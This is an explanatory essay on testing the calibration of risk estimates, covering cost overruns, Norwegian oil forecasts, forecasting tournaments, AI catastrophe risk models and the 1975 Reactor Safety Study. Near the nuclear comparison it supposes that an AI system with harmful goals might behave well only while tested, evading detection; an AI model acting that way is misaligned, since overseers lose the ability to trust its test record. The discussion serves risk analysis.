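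Napier and Liu (2008), in *The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating*, report another good result, for 11 water projects around Sydney. They say that ten had final costs between P10 and P90, where about 80% should fall. Their tables show this for nine of the ten projects with a range, because one project cost less than its P10. But they excluded projects with many large scope changes and subtracted any costs caused by risks that the model had left out. A funder has to pay those costs, so the test shows only that the method works when nothing unexpected happens.

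### Norwegian oil forecasts

The worst record comes from the oil industry, which has plenty of money and expertise. In *Production Forecasting*, Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues studied 56 Norwegian oil fields approved between 1995 and 2017. They compared each field's output in its first four years with the forecasts companies made when they decided to develop it. Low output is the bad outcome, so P10 is the pessimistic forecast, and output should fall below it in only 10% of fields.

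| Result for the 32 fields with usable ranges | Sound forecasts | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Below P10 | 10% | 59% |
| Below P50 | 50% | 84% |
| Between P10 and P90 | 80% | 31% |
| Above P90 | 10% | 10% |

If the fields were independent, well-calibrated P10s would do this badly less than once in a billion times. The P10s were much too high but the P90s were fine, so the ranges needed to be wider only at the low end.

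Bratvold and colleagues assumed that the low and high estimates were P10 and P90, but some companies may have meant other percentiles because early official guidelines did not specify which to use. Mislabelled percentiles could not explain the whole failure, because about 30% of the fields produced less than half of the average forecast. The researchers also removed the effect of late starts, which averaged 202 days and would have made the results worse.

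The forecasts did not improve over the whole period either. The typical shortfall shrank until about 2008, then grew back to its 1996 level, even though companies had adopted more sophisticated probabilistic models. Such models do not help much if their users keep entering optimistic numbers.

Cost forecasts on the Norwegian shelf did better. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Project execution on the NCS* reports that 83% of 66 projects approved from 2007 to 2018 had costs within or below their uncertainty range, although some of those costs were still estimates. An industry can therefore forecast one quantity fairly well and another very badly.

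### Why the figures fail

Testing both P50s and P80s helps narrow down the cause of poor calibration. If half of an agency's P50s hold but only 60% of its P80s do, the middle of the curve is right and the range is too narrow. If far fewer than half of the P50s hold, the whole curve is too low. *Cost overruns in Swedish transport projects* (2011) found that a method called Successive Calculation produced ranges that were too narrow, with an estimated variance significantly lower than the variance of actual outcomes.

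A curve that is too low may reflect optimism or deliberate understatement. It is hard to tell which from the numbers alone, because an honest optimist and a dishonest promoter can submit the same estimate. Odeck and colleagues note that many studies support claims of dishonesty in transport planning, but that decisive proof has been hard to find. Bratvold and colleagues argue that bad luck cannot explain the errors in the oil forecasts, because luck would produce errors in both directions.

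They also suspect some deception, because production forecasts were more optimistic after oil prices had been low, when a company with a marginal field would have needed a higher forecast to get the project approved. This is suggestive, but the relationship is weak within the same year and appears mainly when the researchers compare forecasts with prices two or three years earlier. Trying several delays makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, a later study of 71 fields, examined features that might predict the bias, including field size, reservoir complexity and oil prices, and found that they did not explain it.

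A change of scope, such as a government adding two stations to a railway, can also push a project over its P80, even though the estimator may have priced the original design correctly. Napier and Liu therefore left out projects with large changes. Bratvold and colleagues object that such changes are so common that a forecast should allow for them. The analyst should adjust for changes if the P80 was supposed to cover only a fixed design, but should include their cost in the test if it was supposed to cover whatever the funder would have to pay for.

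Estimates can leave out some risks. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that the agency's analysis does not fully deal with "unknown/unknowns". The auditors also examined nine of the 22 projects in depth and found significant weaknesses in the schedules, risk assessments and cost estimates of five.

Fat tails cause a different problem, because a coverage test counts a 1% overrun and a 121% overrun as equal failures. The British report includes 5,303 IT projects, mostly from outside Britain. The median overrun is 0% and the P80 is 50%, but the average is 42%, even after the researchers removed the most extreme 5% at each end. A few very expensive projects account for much of the total. Similarly, GAO's *NASA Acquisition Management* reports average cost growth of 3% in 2014, but that figure excludes the James Webb Space Telescope.

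A method can pass the test at P80 and still be badly wrong at higher percentiles. Suppose that cost errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, and that an estimator fits a normal curve with the same average and standard deviation. About 88% of outcomes will fall within the estimated P80, which makes the method look cautious. But outcomes will exceed the estimated P99.9 more than six times as often as they should. Checking this directly would take thousands of projects, since only about one project in 1,000 exceeds even an accurate P99.9.

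### When the budget changes the cost

Unlike a weather forecast, a budget affects the spending it predicts. A manager with a contingency can usually find something useful to spend it on, such as better materials or a contractor's disputed claim.

Managers who spend their whole budget can distort a coverage test. Suppose each project receives its full P80, and managers spend all of it even when the project could have cost less. About 20% of projects still exceed their P80, so the P80s pass the test. But every project costs at least its P80, so none stays within its P50. The P50s then appear far too low, even if they accurately forecast what the projects needed to cost.

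Norway gives agencies a lower target "to avoid incentives for the use of contingency reserves", according to Odeck and colleagues. This seems to work somewhat, since the average project finishes about 5% below its full budget.

Managers can also make a bad estimate look good. If a Norwegian agency is about to exceed its budget, it can use the reduction list to build something cheaper. The project then stays within its P85 estimate partly because the public got less than promised. Oil companies can similarly drill more wells when a field produces less than expected. In Bratvold and colleagues' data, average output was above forecast from the sixth year, but many fields had needed investment outside the original plan. This was one reason the researchers counted only the first four years.

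To test the forecast separately from the management, an analyst needs a record of what changed after approval. Without that record, coverage reflects the combined effect of the estimate and the spending rules. That may be enough for a funder who plans to keep the same rules, but it is a poor guide to what would happen under different ones.

### Correcting the label or the amount

Suppose 45% of an agency's past projects cost more than their "P80" estimates. The agency should label new estimates P55 instead until it changes its method. The dollar amounts stay the same, but the funder now knows that the chance of an overrun is about 45%, not 20%.

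The new label is uncertain too. If 11 of the figures held in a record of 20 projects, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage is roughly 32% to 77%. With 110 out of 200, the interval is about 48% to 62%. An agency with only 20 projects should therefore report the count alongside the new label.

A funder who still wants a P80 needs a larger budget. For each of the 20 past projects, the analyst divides the final cost by the stated P80, then ranks the ratios from lowest to highest. Suppose the 17th ratio is 1.25. If the next project is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the new ranking, so the chance that it will be no higher than 1.25 is 17/21, or 81%. The analyst therefore multiplies the next project's stated P80 by 1.25, which raises a P80 of $1,188 to $1,485.

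This correction applies the logic of reference class forecasting to the estimators' own P80s. It works only if there are many similar cases, their outcomes are known soon enough to be useful, and the estimators keep working the same way.

Even governments can struggle to collect enough cases. Norway started its scheme in 2000, and the results for the first 40 projects came out in 2013. Bratvold and colleagues contrast oil forecasting with weather forecasting, where seven-day forecasts had become as accurate as five-day forecasts were 22 years earlier. A weather forecaster can check a prediction within days and immediately make another, while an oil company waits years for each field.

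Similar cases can also be hard to identify. In *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, Nesvold and Bratvold (2022) used 71 Norwegian fields to investigate ways to correct the bias. If no feature of a field predicts how biased its forecast will be, an analyst can do little but apply the same correction to every field. That could fix the average and the overall coverage, but it would not show which fields are likely to produce less than forecast.

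Estimators may change their behaviour just as the analyst learns how to correct for it. According to Odeck and colleagues, Norway's road authorities began to overestimate costs systematically when the country introduced outside reviewers. A correction based on overruns from the 1990s would have raised budgets that were already too high. Promoters who know that officials will multiply every P80 by 1.25 could also cancel the correction by submitting a figure 20% lower.

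## Testing calibration for a catastrophe that has not happened

The coverage test requires many P80s with known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophe. The years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about the risk. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An analyst would need about 300 years without one to rule out a 1% annual risk at 95% confidence, because a period that long would pass without a catastrophe less than 5% of the time at that risk. After ten years without one, the analyst can rule out only annual risks above about 26%.

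These figures also assume that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely if AI keeps becoming more capable.

Survival therefore does little to settle disagreements about the risk. For 2031 to 2050, the AI models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) implied a risk of nearly 0.3% a year, and the human expert panel implied about 0.09%. Someone who thinks these two rates are equally likely to be right, and then sees 20 years without a catastrophe, should lower their probability for AIRO's rate only from 50% to 49%.

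Survival can seriously test only the highest estimates. A 70% chance of extinction within three years implies a 30% chance of surviving that long, while a 1% chance of extinction implies a 99% chance of surviving. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would, after three years without extinction, give the 70% estimate a 23% chance of being right. But the 70% estimate reported earlier assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so if either happens, survival won't count against it.

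A catastrophe would be much more informative than its absence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO's models estimated in September 2026 that the chance of one within 12 months was 0.01%. If one occurred in that period, the evidence would favour a forecaster who had said 1% over the models by 100 to one, although nobody could score the forecasts after human extinction.

### Short-range questions from the 2022 tournament

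Another approach is to test the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, some about the next few years. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

AI progress surprised both superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers results on three language model benchmarks and AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The rapid improvement of language models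 lay behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, which gives little reason to put more trust in the experts' higher estimates of AI risk. The experts expected faster technical change in both AI and climate technology, and this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million.

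Short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risks. This may be because predicting a benchmark score takes different skills from judging whether advanced AI would escape human control, or because 38 questions measure skill too crudely to reveal a modest relationship. Either way, an analyst can't use these scores to decide how much weight to give the concerned and sceptical groups.

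Forecasts that little would happen also tended to score well on these questions. Individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. The same algorithm would give AI catastrophe a probability of zero every year, and it would be right every year until a catastrophe happened. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat an algorithm that extended current trends.

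Another indirect test is how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. They evidently understood the other participants well, but the whole group could still be wrong about AI.

Someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI progress should probably give more weight to rapid progress when estimating the risk of catastrophe. But if the 2026 expert panel's forecasts for 2050 are roughly right, even switching completely from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress would raise the estimate only fivefold, whereas the sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160.

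The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These questions will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, a much shorter period than forecasts to 2100 cover.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted developments in 2025. The AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, ran the survey and recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters of respondents saw a more than 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

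| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
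| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the tournament's superforecasters had, but they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three and had more recent trends to extend. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. This matters because a catastrophe depends on how people use AI and how well others defend against it, which are even harder to predict from benchmark scores.

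SaferAI uses the hacking benchmark Cybench as an indicator in its cyber risk models, so an analyst who had relied on the median forecast would have underestimated the score of the AI available to attackers by 20 percentage points.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated the weapons risk, mainly because they did not expect AI to help non-experts as much as it did. Three questions are too few to test calibration, because even if the probabilities were sound and the events independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time. The ratings also reflect OpenAI's judgment of what its models could do, rather than actual harm.

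People who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about as well on short-range forecasts as those who expected it later. In the tournament, too, people with very different views of the long-term future made similarly accurate short-range forecasts.

### AI parity with superforecasters

AI forecasters likely reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores predictions of real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the leading system, from Cassi AI, as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

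ForecastBench has two types of questions. Dataset questions come from regularly updated sources such as financial and economic statistics, and AI had already matched superforecasters on these by May. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, so answering them takes judgment closer to what catastrophe forecasts need. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

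Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, worked largely alone and did little updating. AI systems have since improved and now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published before the July result, also objects that so many AI systems are entering that one may eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

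On the market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the scores of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none beat that price after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A forecaster could therefore do about as well by copying the price. Copying is sensible when a good price exists, but a score that copying could match is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate risks that no active market has priced well.

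Even undisputed parity would reveal little about accuracy on rare events. ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the error adds (q − p)² to the average penalty. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01. A forecast of 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, even though it is ten times too low. A system could therefore underestimate the probability of every catastrophe this badly with little effect on its score.

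The benchmark also covers much shorter periods than AIRO's models, which forecast as far ahead as 2100. A system can join the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting forecasts. Nobody knows whether superforecasters, the human standard, are calibrated on events 75 years away either. None of AIRO's models at launch came from the companies behind the systems that the institute named in July.

A better test would collect many small probabilities. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events, about 10 should happen, and usually between 4 and 17 will. If the estimates were ten times too low, about 100 would happen. Such a test could establish calibration for ordinary rare events, such as bank failures or sudden resignations, within a year or two. An analyst would still have to argue that skill with those events carries over to AI catastrophe. The institute also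 planned to add quantile questions, in which forecasters give the value at a stated percentile. Researchers could then run the coverage test on AI forecasters' own P50s and P80s.

### Checking the parts of a causal model

Some of a causal model's many inputs concern things that researchers can measure. In their September 2026 account of a workshop on AI risk models, Jackson and colleagues describe several ways to check these models and explain why the usual one, backtesting, is unavailable. An insurer can backtest a flood model by comparing its predictions with flood records. There are no past AI catastrophes to use for such a comparison, and near misses are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, where attacks are common, the data are poor.

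Backtesting is still worth trying for common harms. A modeller could use only data up to 2025 to predict ransomware losses in 2026, then check whether actual losses stayed below the predicted P80. Success would support using the model for ransomware, but the same method could fail for a novel attack on an electricity network.

Uplift trials can test individual steps in a risk model. Researchers give some novices an AI model, give others only ordinary tools, and compare how many complete a task such as breaking into a computer. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before adding the new data to the model. The comparison would be most convincing if modellers registered their predictions in advance, so that they couldn't quietly revise them after seeing the results. For example, they might publish a P10 of 15% and a P90 of 40% for the novices' success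 rate with AI. If 60% then succeed in a large trial, the estimate was probably too low.

Passing such a test leaves much of the model unchecked. If trials established each of five success rates to within 20%, errors in the same direction could still make their product wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Trials also can't measure how many people will attempt a real attack or how much damage it will do.

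*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median estimate of 0.3% from 46 experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Researchers can test whether AI has those abilities. They can't check the fivefold increase in risk in the same way, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely at either level of risk (97% at the lower and 86% at the higher).

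Sensitivity analysis can be done without observed outcomes. The modeller changes one input at a time, or several together, and sees how much the result moves. If doubling the number of attackers barely changes the P80, an error in that number matters less. If a small change in the chance of detection multiplies the P80 by ten, the modeller knows to look for better evidence about detection. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. They accept that a model can pass these checks and still misrepresent the real risk. For example, a model may give stable results even though it omits the main route to catastrophe.

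Modellers can also compare several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence in the estimate should rise if the models agree, and that modellers can learn which assumptions matter most if they don't. Two models might give very different losses but still rank two safeguards in the same order, which could be enough to choose between them. Agreement is weak evidence, though, if the models rely on the same experts or leave out the same risks.

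Weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well in the past. Jackson and colleagues mention it as a possible example for AI. It produces calibrated weather forecasts because forecasters can calculate the weights from a constant supply of outcomes. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the weights for one would have to come from somebody's judgment.

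Their most practical proposal is to keep a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. A new AI model or a documented attack may then show that an assumption is out of date. If the modellers assumed that only experts could carry out an attack, a successful attack by an amateur would be a reason to revise the estimate long before any catastrophe.

### The Reactor Safety Study

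Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. About 50 commercial reactors were operating in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) therefore had to estimate the risk of such an accident without any to observe. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years and about $4 million tracing how failures of parts such as pumps and valves could combine to melt a reactor's core. Before the study began, the regulator's adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

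The team gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it found the error bounds "greatly understated" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The group blamed sparse data, doubtful statistics and poor treatment of failures with a common cause. Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring it.

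An error in the bounds can matter as much as an error in the central estimate. Suppose the frequency of accidents is lognormal, with a P95 five times the P50. The P80 is then 2.3 times the P50, and the average is 1.6 times the P50. If the P95 should be 25 times the P50, the P80 rises to 5.2 times the P50 and the average to 6.8 times. The average is the analyst's probability of an accident, so correcting the bounds alone would roughly quadruple that probability. Lewis and colleagues did not say how wide the bounds should be, but they noted that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for averages and so thought the risk was lower than the study implied.

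The group's harshest criticism was of the team's estimate of the chance that three adjacent control rods, which help shut down a reactor, would all fail. The team put the chance of a single rod failing at one in 10,000. The chance of all three failing would then be one in a trillion if the rods failed independently, or one in a million if 1% of single failures affected every rod. The team took the geometric mean of these two bounds and got one in a billion. The arithmetic mean would have been about 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". People who pool forecasts of AI catastrophe also have to choose between these averages without data to settle the choice.

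Reactor engineers could at least test some of the parts. During a test at a German reactor, operators found that the emergency shutdown system didn't work. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), or about 0.15% a year. With monthly tests, such a fault would last about two weeks on average before it was found, so the system would be out of action about 0.006% of the time. That is four to five times the study's estimate of the chance that the system would fail when needed. A single failure is weak evidence that the estimate was too low, since there would be about a 20% chance of seeing at least one even if the estimate were right, but further tests could add to that evidence.

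Experience with whole reactors was much less useful. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record rules out only meltdown rates above about 1% per reactor-year, by the arithmetic at the start of this section.

### What happened after the review

In January 1979, the commission stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the policy statement and its instructions for staff. The instructions still allowed staff to use the probabilities to compare reactor designs if they considered the criticisms, but warned against placing high confidence in estimates far below what experience could support.

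Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small leaks of coolant, human error and disturbances to normal operation as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was not acting on these findings. The accident involved all three. A model can therefore be useful for deciding what to fix even when nobody can verify its estimate of the total risk.

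The power industry then defended the study's numbers. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the study's average accident probability was at most four times too low and most likely 12 times too high. But it agreed that the error bounds were too narrow, by a factor of 13. The article *WASH-1400 (1981)* compared the study's predictions with the record of operating reactors. It cites a report from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, which concluded that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated".

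Later accidents are harder to use to test the estimate. Cores melted in one reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three at Fukushima in 2011. The American study did not cover Chernobyl's type of reactor. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled all three reactors, so an analyst has to decide whether to count them as one event or three. Regulators and operators had also changed many reactors since 1975, partly because of what they had learned from the study and Three Mile Island. A low accident rate after those changes does not show that the original estimate was too high.

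In 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a new assessment of five plants, after commissioning a peer review of the draft. It is probably the closest precedent for reporting the P50 or P80 of a catastrophe's frequency. NUREG-1150 gave a probability distribution for the annual frequency of core damage at each plant, and advised readers to look at how much of the distribution lay below a limit instead of comparing single numbers. The P95 was between 10 and 100 times the P5. The 1975 study had given a range of a factor of five in each direction, so its upper figure was 25 times its lower one, and the new ranges were not wider for every plant.

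The 1975 study had also covered two of the plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. Their median frequencies were lower in 1990, though the old and new ranges overlapped considerably. At Surry, analysts had discovered that pump seals could fail, which helped raise their estimate of the frequency of small leaks tenfold. But the owners had meanwhile connected the safety systems of the plant's two reactors so that each could support the other, and the total frequency fell. The overlap shows that the two assessments were roughly consistent, but not that either was calibrated, since both used similar methods and Surry had changed between them.

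The commission urged caution about any frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because events missing from the model could easily matter more than those in it. At the Grand Gulf plant, the median estimate was about one in a million, but the P95 was above one in 100,000. Ruling out even a rate of one in 100,000 from operating experience would take about 300,000 reactor-years, or 3,000 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

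### Conditions that reactors meet

This kind of estimate is easier to make for reactors than for AI. A hundred similar reactors produce a hundred reactor-years of experience every year, but there is only one world in which an AI catastrophe could occur. A reactor pump stays much the same for decades and fails often enough for engineers to measure its failure rate, whereas AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities that nobody tested in the old one. Engineers also agree on what core damage is, and the nuclear industry can survive a serious accident and learn from it.

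An AI system with harmful goals might behave well only while its developers were testing it, much as human attackers change their methods when defenders respond. A record of safe tests is therefore weaker evidence about such a system than about a pump or valve, which doesn't try to avoid detection.

Lewis and colleagues accepted subjective probabilities from people with relevant experience, and pointed out that the final betting odds on horse races match the results closely over many races. The team behind the 1975 study used judgment for individual steps toward a core melt, usually from engineers who knew similar equipment, and nobody had to give a probability for the melt as a whole. Lewis and colleagues worried most about events with no precedent, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. An expert who gives one probability for AI catastrophe is judging an entire event of that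 kind.

### Calibration, coherence or neither

Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another. Someone who gives human extinction by 2050 a higher chance than extinction by 2100 has incoherent probabilities, and an analyst can see this without waiting for either date. Coherent probabilities can still be far too high or too low.

| Test | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Years without a catastrophe | Neither, though they count against very high estimates |
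| Accuracy on short-range questions | Calibration on similar questions, if there are enough of them |
| Parity with superforecasters | Neither on its own, because it compares accuracy |
| Backtesting against common harms | Calibration for those harms |
| Uplift trials with registered predictions | Calibration of some inputs, after many trials |
| Sensitivity analysis | Neither, though stable results suggest coherence |
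| Comparison of models | Coherence between the models |

None of these tests can establish that a P80 for the frequency of AI catastrophe is calibrated, but they can help expose bad estimates. An analyst whose registered predictions keep failing, or whose P80 rises tenfold after a minor change to one input, has good reason to widen the range or withdraw the figure.

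## Choosing the percentile and who should choose it

Even if a distribution is perfectly calibrated, the funder still has to choose a point on it. For a construction budget, the best choice depends on how much worse it is to have too little money than too much.

### The cost-ratio rule

If a budget is too small, the funder may have to stop work, renegotiate contracts or cut other programmes, while a budget that is too large ties up money that could have paid for something else. Let Cu be the cost of each dollar of shortfall and Co the cost of each dollar of surplus.

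Now consider adding one dollar to the budget. If the project ends up costing more than the budget, the extra dollar reduces the shortfall and saves Cu. Otherwise it adds to the surplus and costs Co. If F is the probability that the project stays within its budget, the dollar is worth adding as long as (1 − F) × Cu is greater than F × Co. The funder should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

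F = Cu / (Cu + Co).

F is the budget's confidence level, so the formula gives the best percentile. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. If each dollar of shortfall costs 40 cents in disruption and each dollar of surplus wastes 10 cents, F is 0.40/0.50, or 80%. A P80 budget suits a funder for whom a dollar of shortfall costs four times as much as a dollar of surplus. That ratio is one for P50, about 5.7 for Norway's P85, and nine for P90.

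For the example $1,000 project with a standard deviation of $100, these costs average about $20 with a P50 budget, $14 with a P80 budget and $17.50 with a P95 budget. The funder doesn't need to know the ratio precisely, because a budget slightly off the best percentile costs little more.

The rule assumes that every dollar of shortfall does the same damage. If a small overrun is a nuisance but a large one would bankrupt the agency, the funder has to consider how far costs could go beyond the budget, which no single percentile shows.

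### Twenty-five projects with one reserve

A funder of many projects can hold less money for each than a funder of only one. Suppose a ministry has 25 independent projects, and the cost of each is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The P80 of one project is about 116.8, so funding each at P80 requires 2,921.

The total cost has a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of only 100, because independent errors partly cancel and the spread grows with the square root of the number of projects. The P80 of the total is therefore 2,584, or about 103.4 per project, which is roughly each project's P57. Setting aside this amount instead of 2,921 saves the ministry 337. With the full 2,921, the ministry would have less than one chance in 70,000 of running out.

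The saving depends on the ministry being able to move money from projects that finish under budget to those that go over. It also shrinks if the projects tend to go over budget together. If each pair of costs had a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because all the projects use the same steel, the P80 of the total would be about 2,703.

### Why the rule fails for a catastrophe

The cost-ratio rule does not suit AI catastrophe, even with an enormous Cu. If a shortfall were a million times as costly as a surplus, the best level would be P99.9999, but it is unclear what would fall short. No reserve can reverse human extinction, and most spending on AI safety is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, which changes the curve itself. A funder considering a safeguard should therefore compare the curves with and without it.

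The rule still has some use for catastrophes that people could survive. A stockpile of protective equipment would reduce the deaths from an engineered pandemic, for example, and a government could use the rule to help decide how large the stockpile should be.

The portfolio argument also fails, because developers that avoid causing a catastrophe have no surplus to offset the loss from one that does. If ten developers each take an independent 1% risk of causing a global catastrophe, there is about a 9.6% chance that at least one will cause it.

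A project's funder bears most of the consequences of choosing too low a percentile. If an agency paid the full cost of a surplus but only a quarter of the cost of a shortfall, it would choose P50 when P80 was best for the public. An AI developer has an even stronger incentive to choose too low a percentile, because it can keep much of the profit from releasing a model early, while nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside the company.

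### Median, P80 and mean of an uncertain probability

The P80 of harm is zero for any catastrophe with a probability below 20%, so a funder will more often have to choose a point on the distribution of the unknown probability. If that distribution is lognormal with a median of 1% and a P90 of 10%, and any value above 100% is counted as 100%, the P80 is about 4.5% and the mean is about 4.4%.

These two figures are close only by coincidence. The next table keeps the median at 1% and changes the P90.

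| P90 | Median | P80 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 1% | 9.3% | 10.2% |

The mean rises almost fivefold from the first row to the last, while the median stays the same. A report that gave only the median would not show the increase.

For a single decision based on expected value, only the mean matters, because it is the overall chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a funder values avoiding the catastrophe at $10 trillion and can buy a safeguard that would halve its probability, whatever that is. In the middle row, the mean is 4.4%, so the safeguard lowers the overall chance by 2.2 percentage points and is worth $220 billion. It would be worth the same to a funder who was certain that the probability was 4.4%. A funder who used the median of 1% would pay at most $50 billion.

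Aversion to large losses doesn't change this. A funder who thinks 10 million deaths are more than ten times as bad as 1 million can give the larger loss a higher value, but would still multiply that value by the mean probability.

The spread does matter when the same unknown probability applies repeatedly. The analyst in the earlier example was 50% confident that the frequency was 0.2%, 30% confident that it was 1% and 20% confident that it was 8%, for a mean of 2%. If that is an annual frequency, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 15%, compared with about 18% if the frequency were known to be 2%. The chance is lower under uncertainty because most of the risk comes from the 8% possibility, in which a catastrophe would probably happen early and a second one would not raise the chance of having at least one.

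One practical objection to the mean is that it depends heavily on the part of the distribution analysts know least about. In the middle row of the table, about two-thirds of the mean comes from the 10% chance that the probability is above 10%. Two analysts who agree about everything else could report very different means because they estimate the upper tail differently. The P80 is somewhat less sensitive to these differences, but only because it ignores how high the probabilities in the top fifth of the distribution are.

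### Caution when the probabilities are unknown

Many people treat a known 4.4% probability differently from an uncertain one that averages 4.4%. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example of this in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both choices, because red and black would each need a chance below 50%. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

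In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji showed how to make a decision when the probability itself is uncertain. The decision maker works out the expected result under each possible probability, then averages these results using a function that gives extra weight to the bad ones. If the function is linear, it adds no extra weight, and the method is the same as using the mean probability.

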